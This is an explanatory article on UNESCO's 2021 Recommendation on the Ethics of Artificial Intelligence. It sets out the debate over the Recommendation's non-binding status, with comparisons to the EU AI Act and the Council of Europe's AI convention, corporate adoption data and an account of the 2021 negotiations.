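# UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI: the dispute over its non-binding status

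## What the Recommendation says and what legal force it has

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is an international standard that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. It sets out how governments should use and regulate AI, in areas including privacy, police surveillance, carbon emissions and endangered languages. It is addressed to UNESCO's member states, which numbered 193 at the time, but none of them is legally required to follow it. Critics think such a text changes little, while defenders think a binding one would have been narrower, slower or impossible to agree on.

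Sources disagree on the date of adoption. According to the official edition, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the General Conference, where each member state has one vote, adopted the text on 23 November 2021. Some pages give the 24th, probably because the session closed that day. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) gives the 25th and calls the text a first draft, although it was the final version.

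### Hard law, soft law and UNESCO's instruments

Hard law consists of binding rules, including statutes and treaties in force, whose breach has legal consequences such as court-ordered compensation or a regulator's fine. Soft law consists of written norms, international or national, that guide conduct but create no legal obligation. A government that ignores soft law may face embarrassment abroad or pressure at home, but it has broken no law. Whether a text is hard or soft law does not depend on its precision, since some treaties contain little beyond aspirations and some soft-law texts spell out exactly what a ministry ought to do.

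UNESCO's rules of procedure, reprinted in its *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), cover two kinds of instrument, conventions and recommendations. A convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. In a recommendation, the General Conference sets out "principles and norms" on a question it wants regulated internationally and asks member states to apply them through legislation or other steps. Declarations, such as the Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights of 2005, fall outside these rules. They proclaim principles meant to inspire governments and do not carry the follow-up duties that come with conventions and recommendations.

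| | Convention | Recommendation | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed in the General Conference | Two thirds | Simple | Simple, by the general rule |
| States legally bound by the content | Those that ratify | None | None |
| Must members submit it to their competent authorities? | Yes, within a year | Yes, within a year | No |
| Must members report on action taken? | Yes | Yes | No |

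The two main forms, conventions and recommendations, are close enough that if a draft convention wins a simple majority but not two thirds, the General Conference may convert it into a draft recommendation. They differ more in reach, since a convention binds only the states that join it, while a recommendation goes to every member at once. *Evaluation of UNESCO's Periodic Reporting on the Culture Sector's Conventions and Recommendations* (Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders, 2024) lists 194 parties to the World Heritage Convention of 1972 but only 76 to the 2001 convention on underwater cultural heritage.

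In November 2019, before any text had been drafted, UNESCO's General Conference told the Director-General to prepare an instrument on AI ethics "in the form of a recommendation". A group of 24 experts began writing it the following spring. According to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a briefing paper for those experts, the norms in a recommendation are "not subject to ratification" and are meant to influence national laws and practices. The Recommendation's non-binding status therefore dates from 2019, not from the last weeks of negotiation.

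### What is in the text

After a preamble come 141 numbered paragraphs. Most of them belong to three layers, each more concrete than the one before.

| Layer | Paragraphs | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Four values | 13–24 | Human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| Ten principles | 25–47 | Proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; public awareness and literacy; adaptive governance with many parties involved |
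| Eleven policy areas | 50–130 | Ethical impact assessment; governance; data; development and international cooperation; environment; gender; culture; education and research; communication and information; economy and labour; health and well-being |

If someone's application for a welfare benefit fails after an algorithm scores it, the value at stake is human dignity and rights. Under the principle of transparency in paragraph 38, the applicant should be told that an algorithm was involved, be able to find out the reasons for the decision, and have the option of putting a case to a named member of staff who can correct it. Under paragraph 70, in the policy area on governance, states should set clear requirements for transparency and explainability. The right level of transparency depends on the context, since openness can conflict with privacy or security. Paragraph 11 acknowledges that the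 values and principles may conflict and calls for each conflict to be assessed case by case, within the limits of human rights law.

The Recommendation gives no fixed definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology. Instead, it covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". Its term "AI actor" is just as broad, covering any person or body involved in at least one stage of a system's life, from research to disposal. Both a company that trains a model and a person who uses it are therefore AI actors.

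Paragraph 4 addresses the Recommendation to member states, both as users and developers of AI and as the authorities that make the rules for others. It also offers "ethical guidance" to all AI actors, including companies. Companies should develop procedures to identify and prevent harm to human rights (paragraph 51) and monitor their systems at every phase (paragraph 52). Under paragraph 120, a developer from a country with ethical standards for AI should follow them when exporting to a country that has none. But a company that disregards this guidance breaks no rule unless a state has put the same requirements into law, and paragraph 48 leaves it to states to ensure that companies comply. The United States, home to many of the largest AI developers, was not a member of UNESCO in 2021 and followed the drafting sessions as an observer.

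### "On a voluntary basis"

At the end of the preamble, the General Conference asks member states to "apply on a voluntary basis the provisions of this Recommendation" and to pass laws or take other measures where needed, in keeping with their own constitutional practice and international law. Apart from the phrase "on a voluntary basis", this is nearly the stock formula that UNESCO's rules of procedure use for every recommendation. Russia proposed the phrase, and several delegations considered it redundant, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). It did not reduce the text's legal force, because a recommendation has none.

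Although the whole Recommendation is labelled "voluntary", some paragraphs are worded much more strongly than others. Paragraph 26 comes closest to a ban: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour or character and treating them accordingly. The quoted sentence has no exceptions, but it uses "should" rather than "must", and the Recommendation does not define social scoring or mass surveillance.

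Other paragraphs call on states to make binding law. Under paragraph 53, governments should adopt a regulatory framework with a procedure for ethical impact assessments, which examine how a particular AI system is likely to affect people and society. The procedure is meant particularly for public authorities and should include external review. The assessments should be open to the public "where appropriate". Under paragraph 55, states should ensure that harms from AI are investigated and redressed, "by enacting strong enforcement mechanisms and remedial actions".

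The Recommendation addresses enforcement, but paragraph 55 leaves it entirely to each country. Enforcement here means any procedure for establishing a breach and responding with a sanction, an order or a remedy. A state that followed the advice would have courts or regulators able to act against a company or public office whose AI system had harmed someone. If a state passes no law providing for this, nothing in the Recommendation allows UNESCO, another state or an injured person to act against that state.

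The Recommendation's language is weakest on supervising the states themselves. Under paragraph 131, member states should "credibly and transparently monitor and evaluate" their own policies, and UNESCO "can contribute" by developing methods and collecting data. One of those methods is the readiness assessment, a study of how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation, which paragraph 49 reserves for "interested Member States". Under paragraph 134, states "may wish to consider" an ethics commission, an observatory or another monitoring mechanism, so a government that considers all of these and sets up none has still done what the paragraph suggests.

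The Recommendation does use the word "must", mostly to restate existing obligations. For instance, new national legislation on AI "must comply with Member States' human rights law obligations" (paragraph 61), which come from treaties the states have ratified and bind them with or without the Recommendation. There are exceptions, such as paragraph 86, under which the precautionary principle "must be favoured" when nobody can show that an AI application will work as intended or justify its use through safeguards. Even there, "must" has no legal force. Under paragraph 141, the last in the text, nothing in the Recommendation replaces or alters states' obligations under international law.

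### The duties that do bind

The Recommendation's content is not binding, but UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1945) attaches two duties to every recommendation. The Constitution is a treaty that every UNESCO member has accepted, so these duties are legally binding.

The first duty is in Article IV, paragraph 4. Each member state "shall submit recommendations or conventions to its competent authorities" within a year of the close of the session that adopted them. The 2021 session closed on 24 November, so the deadline for the AI text was 24 November 2022. The article does not define "competent authorities", but the term most naturally means the bodies with the power to act on the text, such as a parliament or a ministry. Under the second duty, in Article VIII, each member "shall submit" reports to UNESCO at times the General Conference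 decides, including reports "on the action taken upon the recommendations and conventions".

Both duties are procedural. As the two articles are worded, a government could send the Recommendation to its parliament with advice to ignore it, report to UNESCO that no action had been taken, and still meet its obligations in full.

Under the 1996 edition of the rules of procedure, UNESCO sends each member a certified copy of the adopted text so that the government can pass it on. Initial reports are due at least two months before the next ordinary session of the General Conference, which may ask for more later. The General Conference considers the reports and sends a general report with its comments to the member states and the United Nations. By 2020 the usual interval between reports was four years. UNESCO's briefing paper from that year describes states as "invited" to report, while Sediakina-Rivière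 and Saunders, who work in UNESCO's internal oversight service, describe them as "required" to report on recommendations in the field of culture. The word "shall" in the Constitution supports "required".

A state that fails to submit or report is in breach of a treaty, but neither article provides a penalty, and the rules of procedure go no further than comments. UNESCO's founding treaty does contain a penalty for unpaid dues. Under Article IV, a member whose unpaid dues exceed its contributions for the current and the previous year loses its vote in the General Conference, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. The General Conference added that rule in 1949, so the member states have been willing to penalize a missed obligation, but they chose to do so for non-payment.

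Right to Education's *UNESCO instruments*, a guide from an advocacy group, describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to implement UNESCO's recommendations even though these are non-binding. The strength of that obligation is hard to measure, but reporting gives a rough idea, since submitting a report is about the least a government can do. For three older recommendations, on artists, museums and historic cities, Sediakina-Rivière and Saunders found that fewer than a third of member states had reported in the latest round. Governments blamed staff shortages, trouble collecting data and too many questions. The evaluators proposed a common reporting platform and better use of the data, but did not propose sanctions.

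Reporting rates were higher for conventions than for recommendations. Nearly all parties to the World Heritage Convention reported, but that convention also had far more money for training and online systems, so the comparison proves little about legal force. The 1970 convention against illicit trade in cultural property is a fairer test because it had no budget for training or a reporting platform, and more than two thirds of its parties still reported. Part of the remaining gap may exist because those parties chose to join, while a recommendation is addressed to every member state, including those that never wanted it.

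## The case that the Recommendation is too weak

Critics complain that a government can endorse the Recommendation and carry on as before, that its wording is too loose to settle hard cases, and that nobody can enforce it. These complaints are independent, since a text can be vague or exact whether or not it is binding. Some of the best-known critics were writing about AI ethics codes in general, and several of them wrote before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation.

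### A state can endorse the text and ignore it

In November 2021, China joined the other members in backing the Recommendation, which has a clause rejecting social scoring and mass surveillance, although China had the world's largest surveillance system, according to the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm*. The research firm Comparitech had counted 16 Chinese cities among the world's 20 most surveilled. Gabriela Ramos, then the UNESCO official responsible for the text, named no country when she explained the clause. She also did not comment on whether China would comply, according to Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), which summarized a Politico article.

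Because the Recommendation does not define social scoring, Chinese officials can maintain that no part of the country's "social credit" system falls under paragraph 26. The system consists largely of blacklists of people who defied court orders and ratings of companies, while scores for individuals have appeared mostly in local pilot schemes.

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) points out that the Recommendation calls for "equitable access" to AI but gives nobody an enforceable right to it.

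Defenders reply that endorsement is a political commitment, and that governments face consequences for breaking one in public. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) takes this view and describes the text as "signed by 193 countries", but no state signs a UNESCO recommendation. The General Conference adopts it in a single decision, and a government with doubts can let it pass, so adoption is weaker evidence of commitment than a signature would be.

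Even though it is non-binding, the Recommendation gives critics some leverage over China. According to Monitaur's summary, this was the first time China had backed an international organisation's call to stop using AI for mass surveillance. Other governments and Chinese citizens can now quote that position back to Beijing. But such pressure works only on a government that minds being embarrassed, and only where people are free to apply it.

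### The wording leaves too much open

The most detailed criticism of the text itself came from Global Partners Digital (GPD), a human rights organisation that took part in the consultations. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (April 2021), GPD objected to the idea of an "ethical" standard. Human rights law already covers most of the harms at issue, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, and governments are unlikely to give any new ethical framework the same standing. GPD feared that some governments would welcome ethics as a way around their legal obligations.

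The drafters addressed part of this objection. GPD reviewed the final text in August, under the same title. It found the document more firmly grounded in human rights law and welcomed the new language on social scoring and mass surveillance, but it still had three concerns.

One criticism was that the text left terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies undefined, so a government could interpret them in ways that conflict with its human rights obligations. In *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), Angshuman Kaushik, a researcher in AI policy, found similar gaps in the operative paragraphs, which say that companies and states should take "appropriate measures" to monitor AI systems but do not indicate what would count. Paragraph 62 recommends outside oversight of AI in sensitive fields, including the judiciary, and Kaushik asked whether a data protection authority could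 supervise an independent court.

GPD also considered the provisions on human oversight too weak. Under paragraph 36, life and death decisions should not be left to AI systems "as a rule", which allows exceptions and covers few decisions. GPD wanted human involvement wherever an automated decision could have legal effects or serious consequences for someone's rights, as in criminal sentencing. This criticism is fair to paragraph 36 but too harsh on the Recommendation as a whole. Paragraph 26 calls for a final human decision whenever the effects may be irreversible or hard to reverse, whereas the April draft had limited this to life and death decisions. Paragraph 38 adds human review of decisions that affect a person's rights, but only after the machine has decided and only if the person asks.

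GPD also worried that UNESCO's new ethical impact assessments might distract governments and companies from assessments based purely on human rights. Paragraph 50 of the Recommendation offers some protection by requiring the assessments to cover human rights, but a company could still publish a broad ethical review in which a rights violation is one item among many.

The Recommendation's principles can also conflict, and paragraph 11 leaves such conflicts to a "contextual assessment". Weuts, Bleher and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in Higher Education*, argue that frameworks built on principles offer too little guidance when, for instance, privacy and transparency conflict. They discuss the use of such frameworks, including UNESCO's, in university teaching, but the point applies outside universities too. The best reply is that courts also weigh rights against each other case by case,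 and this does not make constitutional law useless. But courts publish rulings that guide later cases, while paragraph 11 gives no one the job of ruling. Two ministries could therefore resolve the same conflict in opposite ways and both claim to follow the Recommendation.

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher in data ethics, made a broader criticism in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). The paper compares AI with medicine, which also relies on a few general principles. Doctors share an aim and owe duties to their patients. They have a long professional tradition, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish them. Mittelstadt argued that AI developers lack all of these, so their agreement on principles may hide deep disagreement about what to do. Luke Munn went further in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), calling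 such principles meaningless because their terms are contested, isolated because industry and technical education largely ignore them, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences.

Both authors criticized AI principles in general, and Mittelstadt wrote two years before the Recommendation existed. Their arguments apply more strongly to its ten principles than to its eleven policy areas. A government that followed paragraph 55 and passed laws on enforcement would create some of the accountability that Mittelstadt found missing.

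The text is also detailed, so it is not quite right to call it too general. In April 2021 GPD complained that it contained around 100 detailed recommendations with no order of priority, listing impact assessments beside advice on AI in museums and digital training for artists. On some subjects the detail is an advantage. *The Gender Code* (2025) compares UNESCO's text with those of the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and finds that only UNESCO's puts gender at the forefront, with specific requests on women's entrepreneurship and on diversity in research and industry.

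Outside researchers have also turned the principles into something they can measure. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which compares countries, matches most of the principles to its own themes. Human oversight and non-discrimination each have a direct counterpart, but sustainability corresponds to five themes as different as environmental impact, children's rights and AI literacy. That breadth gives the critics some support. The index shows that the principles can be made precise, but the precision comes from the index rather than the Recommendation.

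### Nobody can enforce it

Thilo Hagendorff gave an early version of this objection in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an analysis of 21 major guidelines. There are few ways to enforce ethical demands beyond damaging a reputation or excluding someone from a professional body. Hagendorff thought this was part of the appeal of ethics to companies, which could point to their own commitments whenever someone proposed a law. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of documents from several countries, raised the related worry that initiatives without legal force are "window dressing" while harmful uses of AI continue.

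These works also predate the Recommendation, and Hagendorff's point about discouraging legislation fits it poorly because governments, not companies, wrote the text and used it to call for legislation. The EU's member states, all of which belong to UNESCO, went on to approve the AI Act in 2024.

More recent critics do address UNESCO. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes institutional enforcement and monitoring as limited, despite UNESCO's efforts on behalf of minorities and indigenous communities. Weuts and colleagues write that the recommendations "stop short of holding industry meaningfully accountable", but they are discussing AI ethics education, not corporate regulation as a whole.

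Relying on states for enforcement does little for people whose own state has not followed paragraph 55, though a defender can answer that UNESCO has no police or courts, so only states could enforce the Recommendation.

### What a person subjected to social scoring can do

Suppose a city uses an AI system to score residents' trustworthiness from their unpaid bills, traffic offences and social media posts. A woman with a low score loses her place on the waiting list for public housing. Her country endorsed the Recommendation in 2021 but has passed no law on social scoring.

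She can cite paragraph 26 in a national court. In most legal systems the judge could use it to interpret an existing right, such as a constitutional right to privacy, but could not decide the case on paragraph 26 alone. If national law contains no right that covers her situation, she loses. She also cannot bring a complaint to UNESCO against the city or the government for breaching the Recommendation.

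UNESCO has a separate human rights complaints procedure, dating from 1978. A victim, or a person or organisation with reliable knowledge of a violation, can write to a committee of UNESCO's Executive Board. But the complaint must concern rights within UNESCO's fields, chiefly education, science, culture and freedom of information and expression. A lost place on a housing list would probably fall outside them. The woman would have a better case if the low score had barred her from a university, or if the city had marked her down for posting about politics, but she would still be relying on her human rights, with paragraph 26 as supporting material at most. The committee works confidentially and tries to reach a friendly settlement with the government. It cannot award her compensation or order the city to stop.

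Her other international option is a complaint under a treaty. If her country has accepted individual complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, she can bring a privacy claim to the UN Human Rights Committee after trying the national courts. The committee cannot force a government to act on its findings, but her claim would at least rest on a legal obligation. People in China cannot use this option because China has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

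She would have much stronger legal protection in the European Union. The AI Act bans AI systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is either in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. Losing housing over traffic offences and social media posts plausibly meets both conditions. The ban covers both public bodies and companies. She could invoke it in court or complain to the national market surveillance authority, which can order the practice to stop.

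The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the penalties for breaching it since 2 August 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses that these are ceilings and that the actual amount depends on the case. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) dates the start of enforcement by the Commission and national authorities to 2 August 2026. The Commission's new powers from that date apply to general-purpose AI models, not to a city's scoring scheme. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that the Commission can evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

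The Act has gaps too. Each EU country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so the city might pay nothing. Any fine would go to the state, and the woman would have to seek compensation under other laws. The Act also exempts systems used solely for national security and has no general ban on mass surveillance. As written, UNESCO's prohibition is broader, but the European one is far more useful to her because an authority can act on it.

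### How far the text reaches companies

The best evidence on whether companies use the Recommendation comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO itself. Researchers used a language model to extract what 2,972 companies had disclosed about AI in annual reports, policies and web pages. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and the companies could correct or add to the results.

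Of these companies, 43.7% reported an AI strategy or guidelines, but only 13% said they followed any AI governance framework. One chart label gives 28.7%, and the launch text from the UN Innovation Network's *Responsible AI in practice* gives "one in ten". The 13% figure fits the study's other numbers better. For 28.7% to be right, the six sectors without a published rate would have to average almost 40%, but most sectors in the study are below 15%.

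| Framework | Legal status | Share of the companies that cite any framework |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | 53% |
| AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute | Voluntary | 12% |
| AI standards of the international bodies ISO and IEC | Voluntary | 10% |

UNESCO's text is not among the top three, and the study gives no figure for it. If it ranks below the ISO and IEC standards, at most 10% of the 13% cite it, or about 1.3% of the whole sample (some 39 companies). This inference is fairly safe, and the result is poor for a text that was one of the study's preset answers.

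The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO conclude that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when the law requires it, and they see a strong case for mandatory reporting. Nearly half of the companies that cite the EU AI Act operate outside the EU. Many of them presumably cite it because it also covers foreign firms that sell there.

However, the NIST framework and the ISO and IEC standards are voluntary and still ranked above UNESCO's text, so the ranking does not prove that legal force is what matters. They were written for organisations that build or use AI, with procedures a compliance department can follow, and companies can be certified against some ISO standards. The Recommendation is addressed primarily to governments. A company might also follow a national law modelled on it without mentioning UNESCO.

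The study is also limited because it records what companies publish, not what they do. Companies may have good practices they don't report, or claim adherence despite bad practice. Still, disclosures on matters the Recommendation covers are a better test than mentions of its name, and few companies made them. Only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Only 15.4% said they could trace the ethical effects of their systems to a responsible person or organisation, which paragraph 35 asks states to make possible at every stage. Fewer than one in ten reported human rights impact assessments. GPD's fear that ethical assessments would displace these is hard to test when so few companies report any assessment.

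The sample probably also misses some of the most important developers. The researchers chose companies within each sector by market capitalisation and number of employees, which favours large listed firms. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly listed in 2025, so they are unlikely to be included, although investors could also nominate companies.

UNESCO has tried to win over companies directly. In February 2024, at a UNESCO forum in Slovenia, eight organisations promised to build the Recommendation's values and principles into the design and use of their AI systems. They were the mobile industry association GSMA, the food technology firm Innit, Lenovo, LG AI Research, Mastercard, Microsoft, Salesforce and Telefónica. They also promised to identify harmful effects of their systems and to prevent, reduce or remedy them, in line with national law. Microsoft was the only leading American developer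 to sign; OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not.

Three months later all four companies, along with Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Those commitments were also voluntary, so a dislike of voluntary promises does not explain the four companies' earlier absence. The Seoul commitments dealt with severe risks from the most advanced models, a subject closer to these companies' own safety work than UNESCO's wide agenda.

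Microsoft and Telefónica lead UNESCO's Business Council for Ethics of AI, whose members have pledged to implement the Recommendation. The council helps members exchange experience and spread good practice but does not police them, so their pledge, like the Recommendation, lacks enforcement.

### The United States comes and goes

Most of the companies missing from the 2024 pledge are American, and their government's relationship with UNESCO has been unstable. The first Trump administration withdrew the United States at the end of 2018, so it only observed the negotiations in 2021. Zhuang reported in *Eye on AI as US-China rivalry enters new frontier with Unesco policymaking* that the United States rejoined in July 2023, after 132 states voted for its return and China opposed it. One observer told Zhuang that the United States had a strong interest in blocking China's efforts to set global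 AI standards.

In July 2025 the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave UNESCO again. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States is still a member in early December 2026 and is due to leave at the end of the month.

The US departure changes little legally. The deadline for submitting the Recommendation to national authorities had passed before the United States rejoined, so reporting was the main duty left, and that will end with its membership. American companies can still use the text as guidance, as they could in 2021. But from January 2027, the Recommendation's request that states make companies comply will no longer apply to the United States, where most leading AI developers are based.

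## The case for a non-binding text

Most defenders of the Recommendation concede that nobody can enforce it. But they argue that a treaty on the same subjects would have covered less and taken longer, and that many of the states that matter most would not have joined.

### Why states choose soft law

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, gave the standard account. They call an arrangement fully "hard" only if its rules are binding and precise and a third party, such as a court, has authority to apply them. Relaxing any of these conditions makes it softer, and governments often prefer that. Binding treaties take a lot of work to negotiate, because ministries have to work out what burdens each clause might impose later. Treaties also limit a government's freedom of action, especially when an outside court can overrule it. Soft law reduces both problems.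 States that disagree, or cannot yet tell how a problem will develop, can settle on something now and leave firmer commitments until they know more.

Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, add a less obvious reason. Penalties between states usually hurt both sides, since a country that restricts trade with a treaty-breaker loses trade too. If one government punished another because a ministry there had refused to explain its welfare algorithm, both countries would be poorer, and the punishing country would gain almost nothing. On this reasoning, states should keep such rules non-binding. The argument explains that choice better than it justifies it, because it counts only losses to states and leaves out the loss to the person the algorithm harmed, who lives in the country that broke the rule.

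Guzman and Meyer also argue that states unsure whether today's rules will suit them later do better with rules they can adjust without formal renegotiation. Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, two scholars of technology governance, make this case for AI, which changes faster than legislatures or treaty conferences can act. They acknowledge the weakness of soft law. Only about three in ten of the 634 soft-law programmes on AI in their 2021 survey mentioned any means of enforcement. They propose that insurers, research funders and journals demand compliance where governments do not.

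A text that is easy to revise has an advantage only if members revise it. The OECD adopted its own recommendation on AI in 2019 and revised it in 2023 and 2024, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* notes. UNESCO's members could adopt a revised text by simple majority, but they did not do so at the ordinary sessions of 2023 and 2025, even though the Recommendation predates ChatGPT. UNESCO is generally slow to revise its recommendations. It did not revise its 1974 recommendation on education for international understanding until 2023.

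The argument from speed is also weaker than it looks. UNESCO's members adopted the AI text two years after deciding to prepare it, but they have produced a treaty just as fast. They commissioned a convention on the diversity of cultural expressions in October 2003 and adopted it in October 2005, and it entered into force in March 2007. That convention largely confirms governments' right to support their own culture, which is easier to accept than a limit on surveillance. The United States voted against it and never joined, so the example does support the defenders' argument about membership.

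### What the 2021 negotiations show

If the theory is right, states should have accepted stronger content in the Recommendation because it did not bind them. The rapporteur's report on the negotiations offers a partial test. Experts from 102 member states met online in April and June 2021. The first session covered so little of the draft that delegates added 12 days of consultations, in which 130 experts from 70 countries worked through more than 300 amendments. Under the agreed method, an amendment had to preserve "the effectiveness of this non-binding instrument".

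The report twice gives non-binding status as a reason for keeping the text strong. Russia and Iran wanted paragraph 75, on open data, to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused because the Recommendation was non-binding and everyone understood that each country's laws would be respected. Governments with the same concern would have had much more reason to insist on such a reference if they had been negotiating a treaty.

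The second case concerns companies. After accepting Russia's phrase "on a voluntary basis" in the preamble, delegates turned to the next paragraph, which asks states to involve businesses and others in carrying out the Recommendation. Following an intensive discussion, they agreed not to weaken this wording "too much", because the text was non-binding and now said so. Russia still recorded a reservation. This is the closest the record comes to showing a trade, in which delegates accepted a phrase with no legal effect and kept firmer language about business.

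Several other provisions stayed in the text despite objections. One protects whistle-blowers, which troubled Russia and Iran. Another says that serious threats to human rights may require sharing code or datasets, which Singapore thought could compromise trade secrets and cybersecurity. But UNESCO's report does not attribute keeping either provision to the text's legal status.

Some of the record weakens the case for a non-binding text. Earlier wording had described access to information, and being told about algorithmic processing, as rights. Some delegations wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the meeting dropped the label from both. States also limited how far they could be supervised. During the consultations, they added the words "interested Member States" to paragraph 49 so that UNESCO would carry out readiness assessments only where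 a government wanted one. Russia wanted both the readiness and the ethical impact assessments to be available only "upon request", and it called the section on monitoring premature and too focused on evaluation. The chair ruled that these amendments came too late, and many delegations also disagreed with them, pointing out that paragraph 49 already limited UNESCO to willing states. Non-binding status seems to have helped most with wording about companies and least with wording about the supervision of governments.

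Delegates spent more than 40 hours in the consultations arguing over such sentences, and they cared whether the text called something a right. They evidently expected the wording to matter somewhere, whether in domestic politics, in court or in a later treaty. A critic can object, with some force, that a government gives up little by accepting stronger language it can ignore, but this does not explain why the delegates cared so much about the wording.

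The record cannot settle the main question because no binding draft existed for comparison. It is a summary that names states mainly when they asked for a concern to be noted, and it does not mention the Recommendation's strongest clause, on social scoring and mass surveillance. It also does not show universal engagement, since nearly half of UNESCO's members did not attend and only 48 had sent written comments on the first draft.

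### The binding alternative

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, is a better comparison. It began work on AI at almost the same time as UNESCO but chose a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, meant to keep the use of AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

| | UNESCO's Recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
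|---|---|---|
| Start of work | November 2019 | September 2019 |
| Text open to states | Adopted November 2021 | Opened for signature September 2024 |
| Reach | All 193 member states in 2021 | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified |
| Companies | Ethical guidance; states should ensure compliance | States must address the risks but choose how |
| National security | No exemption | States need not apply the treaty; defence is outside it |
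| Domestic oversight | States "may wish to consider" various mechanisms | States must have an independent oversight body |

The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed the signatures and the single ratification as of 23 October 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May, 20 months after signing, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The European Parliament voted 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

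The convention's official text requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Council of Europe, 2024). The EU is not a member state, so it does not count towards those three. Once these conditions are met, the convention takes at least another three months to enter into force. Even if four states had ratified the day after that October record, the convention could not apply before February 2027.

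The Council of Europe's AI treaty has a small membership, and several major countries have not signed or ratified it themselves. A Council of Europe leaflet includes all the G7 countries among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are there only through the EU. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified. China has not signed. Because it took no part in drafting the treaty, it could join only after entry into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it. The Recommendation does apply to China, though it may place few demands on the country.

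The drafting history of the Council of Europe's AI treaty supports the claim that a binding text would have been narrower. Stoyanova (2025) compared the published drafts in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The first, from June 2022, applied to public and private actors and gave people specific rights, including the rights to access records, have a human review decisions, and know when they were dealing with a machine. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and the list of rights, and the final treaty did not restore them. Paragraph 38 of UNESCO's Recommendation still recommends human review and telling people about algorithmic decisions, though it no longer describes being told as a right.

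Binding form may not be the only reason the safeguards were diluted. Civil society groups blamed the United States, which took part as a non-member. Outsiders cannot test this because the negotiating positions are secret. Stoyanova also argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak, because courts can interpret them in light of human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind states, already uses other Council of Europe treaties this way.

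The treaty would add less for companies than its legal status suggests. It binds states, and each state must declare how it will deal with private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, so the treaty changes little for companies there.

The convention also has no sanctions. Parties report on their actions within two years of joining and periodically after that, discuss problems at a conference, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. By Abbott and Snidal's standard it is binding but otherwise fairly soft, because its wording is general and it has no outside judge. The Council of Europe's own feasibility study had proposed this design as one option, with arguments that a defender of UNESCO could also use. It said that detailed obligations might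 be premature, that states would accept broad ones more readily, and that rigid rules could hold back innovation. The treaty will also be hard to amend, because a change takes effect only once every party has accepted it.

Still, the duty to have an independent oversight body improves on UNESCO's text. The body must have the powers and resources to do its job. A government that ratified the treaty but set up no such body would breach international law.

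### Whether soft law hardens

Defenders also say that a non-binding text can be a first step towards binding law. UNESCO has taken this route before, on the illicit trade in cultural property. Its General Conference adopted a recommendation against the trade in 1964 and a convention in 1970, which now has more than 140 parties. But several countries with large art markets joined much later, including the United States in 1983, the United Kingdom in 2002 and Germany in 2007. If AI followed the same path, the states where the main developers are based might be the last to accept binding rules.

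The Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights is a less encouraging case. UNESCO adopted it in 1997, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it a year later. It rejects the reproductive cloning of human beings. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against such cloning in 2001, and hardly any government defended the practice. The talks failed because states disagreed over whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for another non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34. Many countries did ban reproductive cloning in their own law, and the Council of Europe opened a binding protocol against it in 1998. UNESCO deserves little credit for that protocol, because the Council negotiated it while UNESCO was still working on its declaration.

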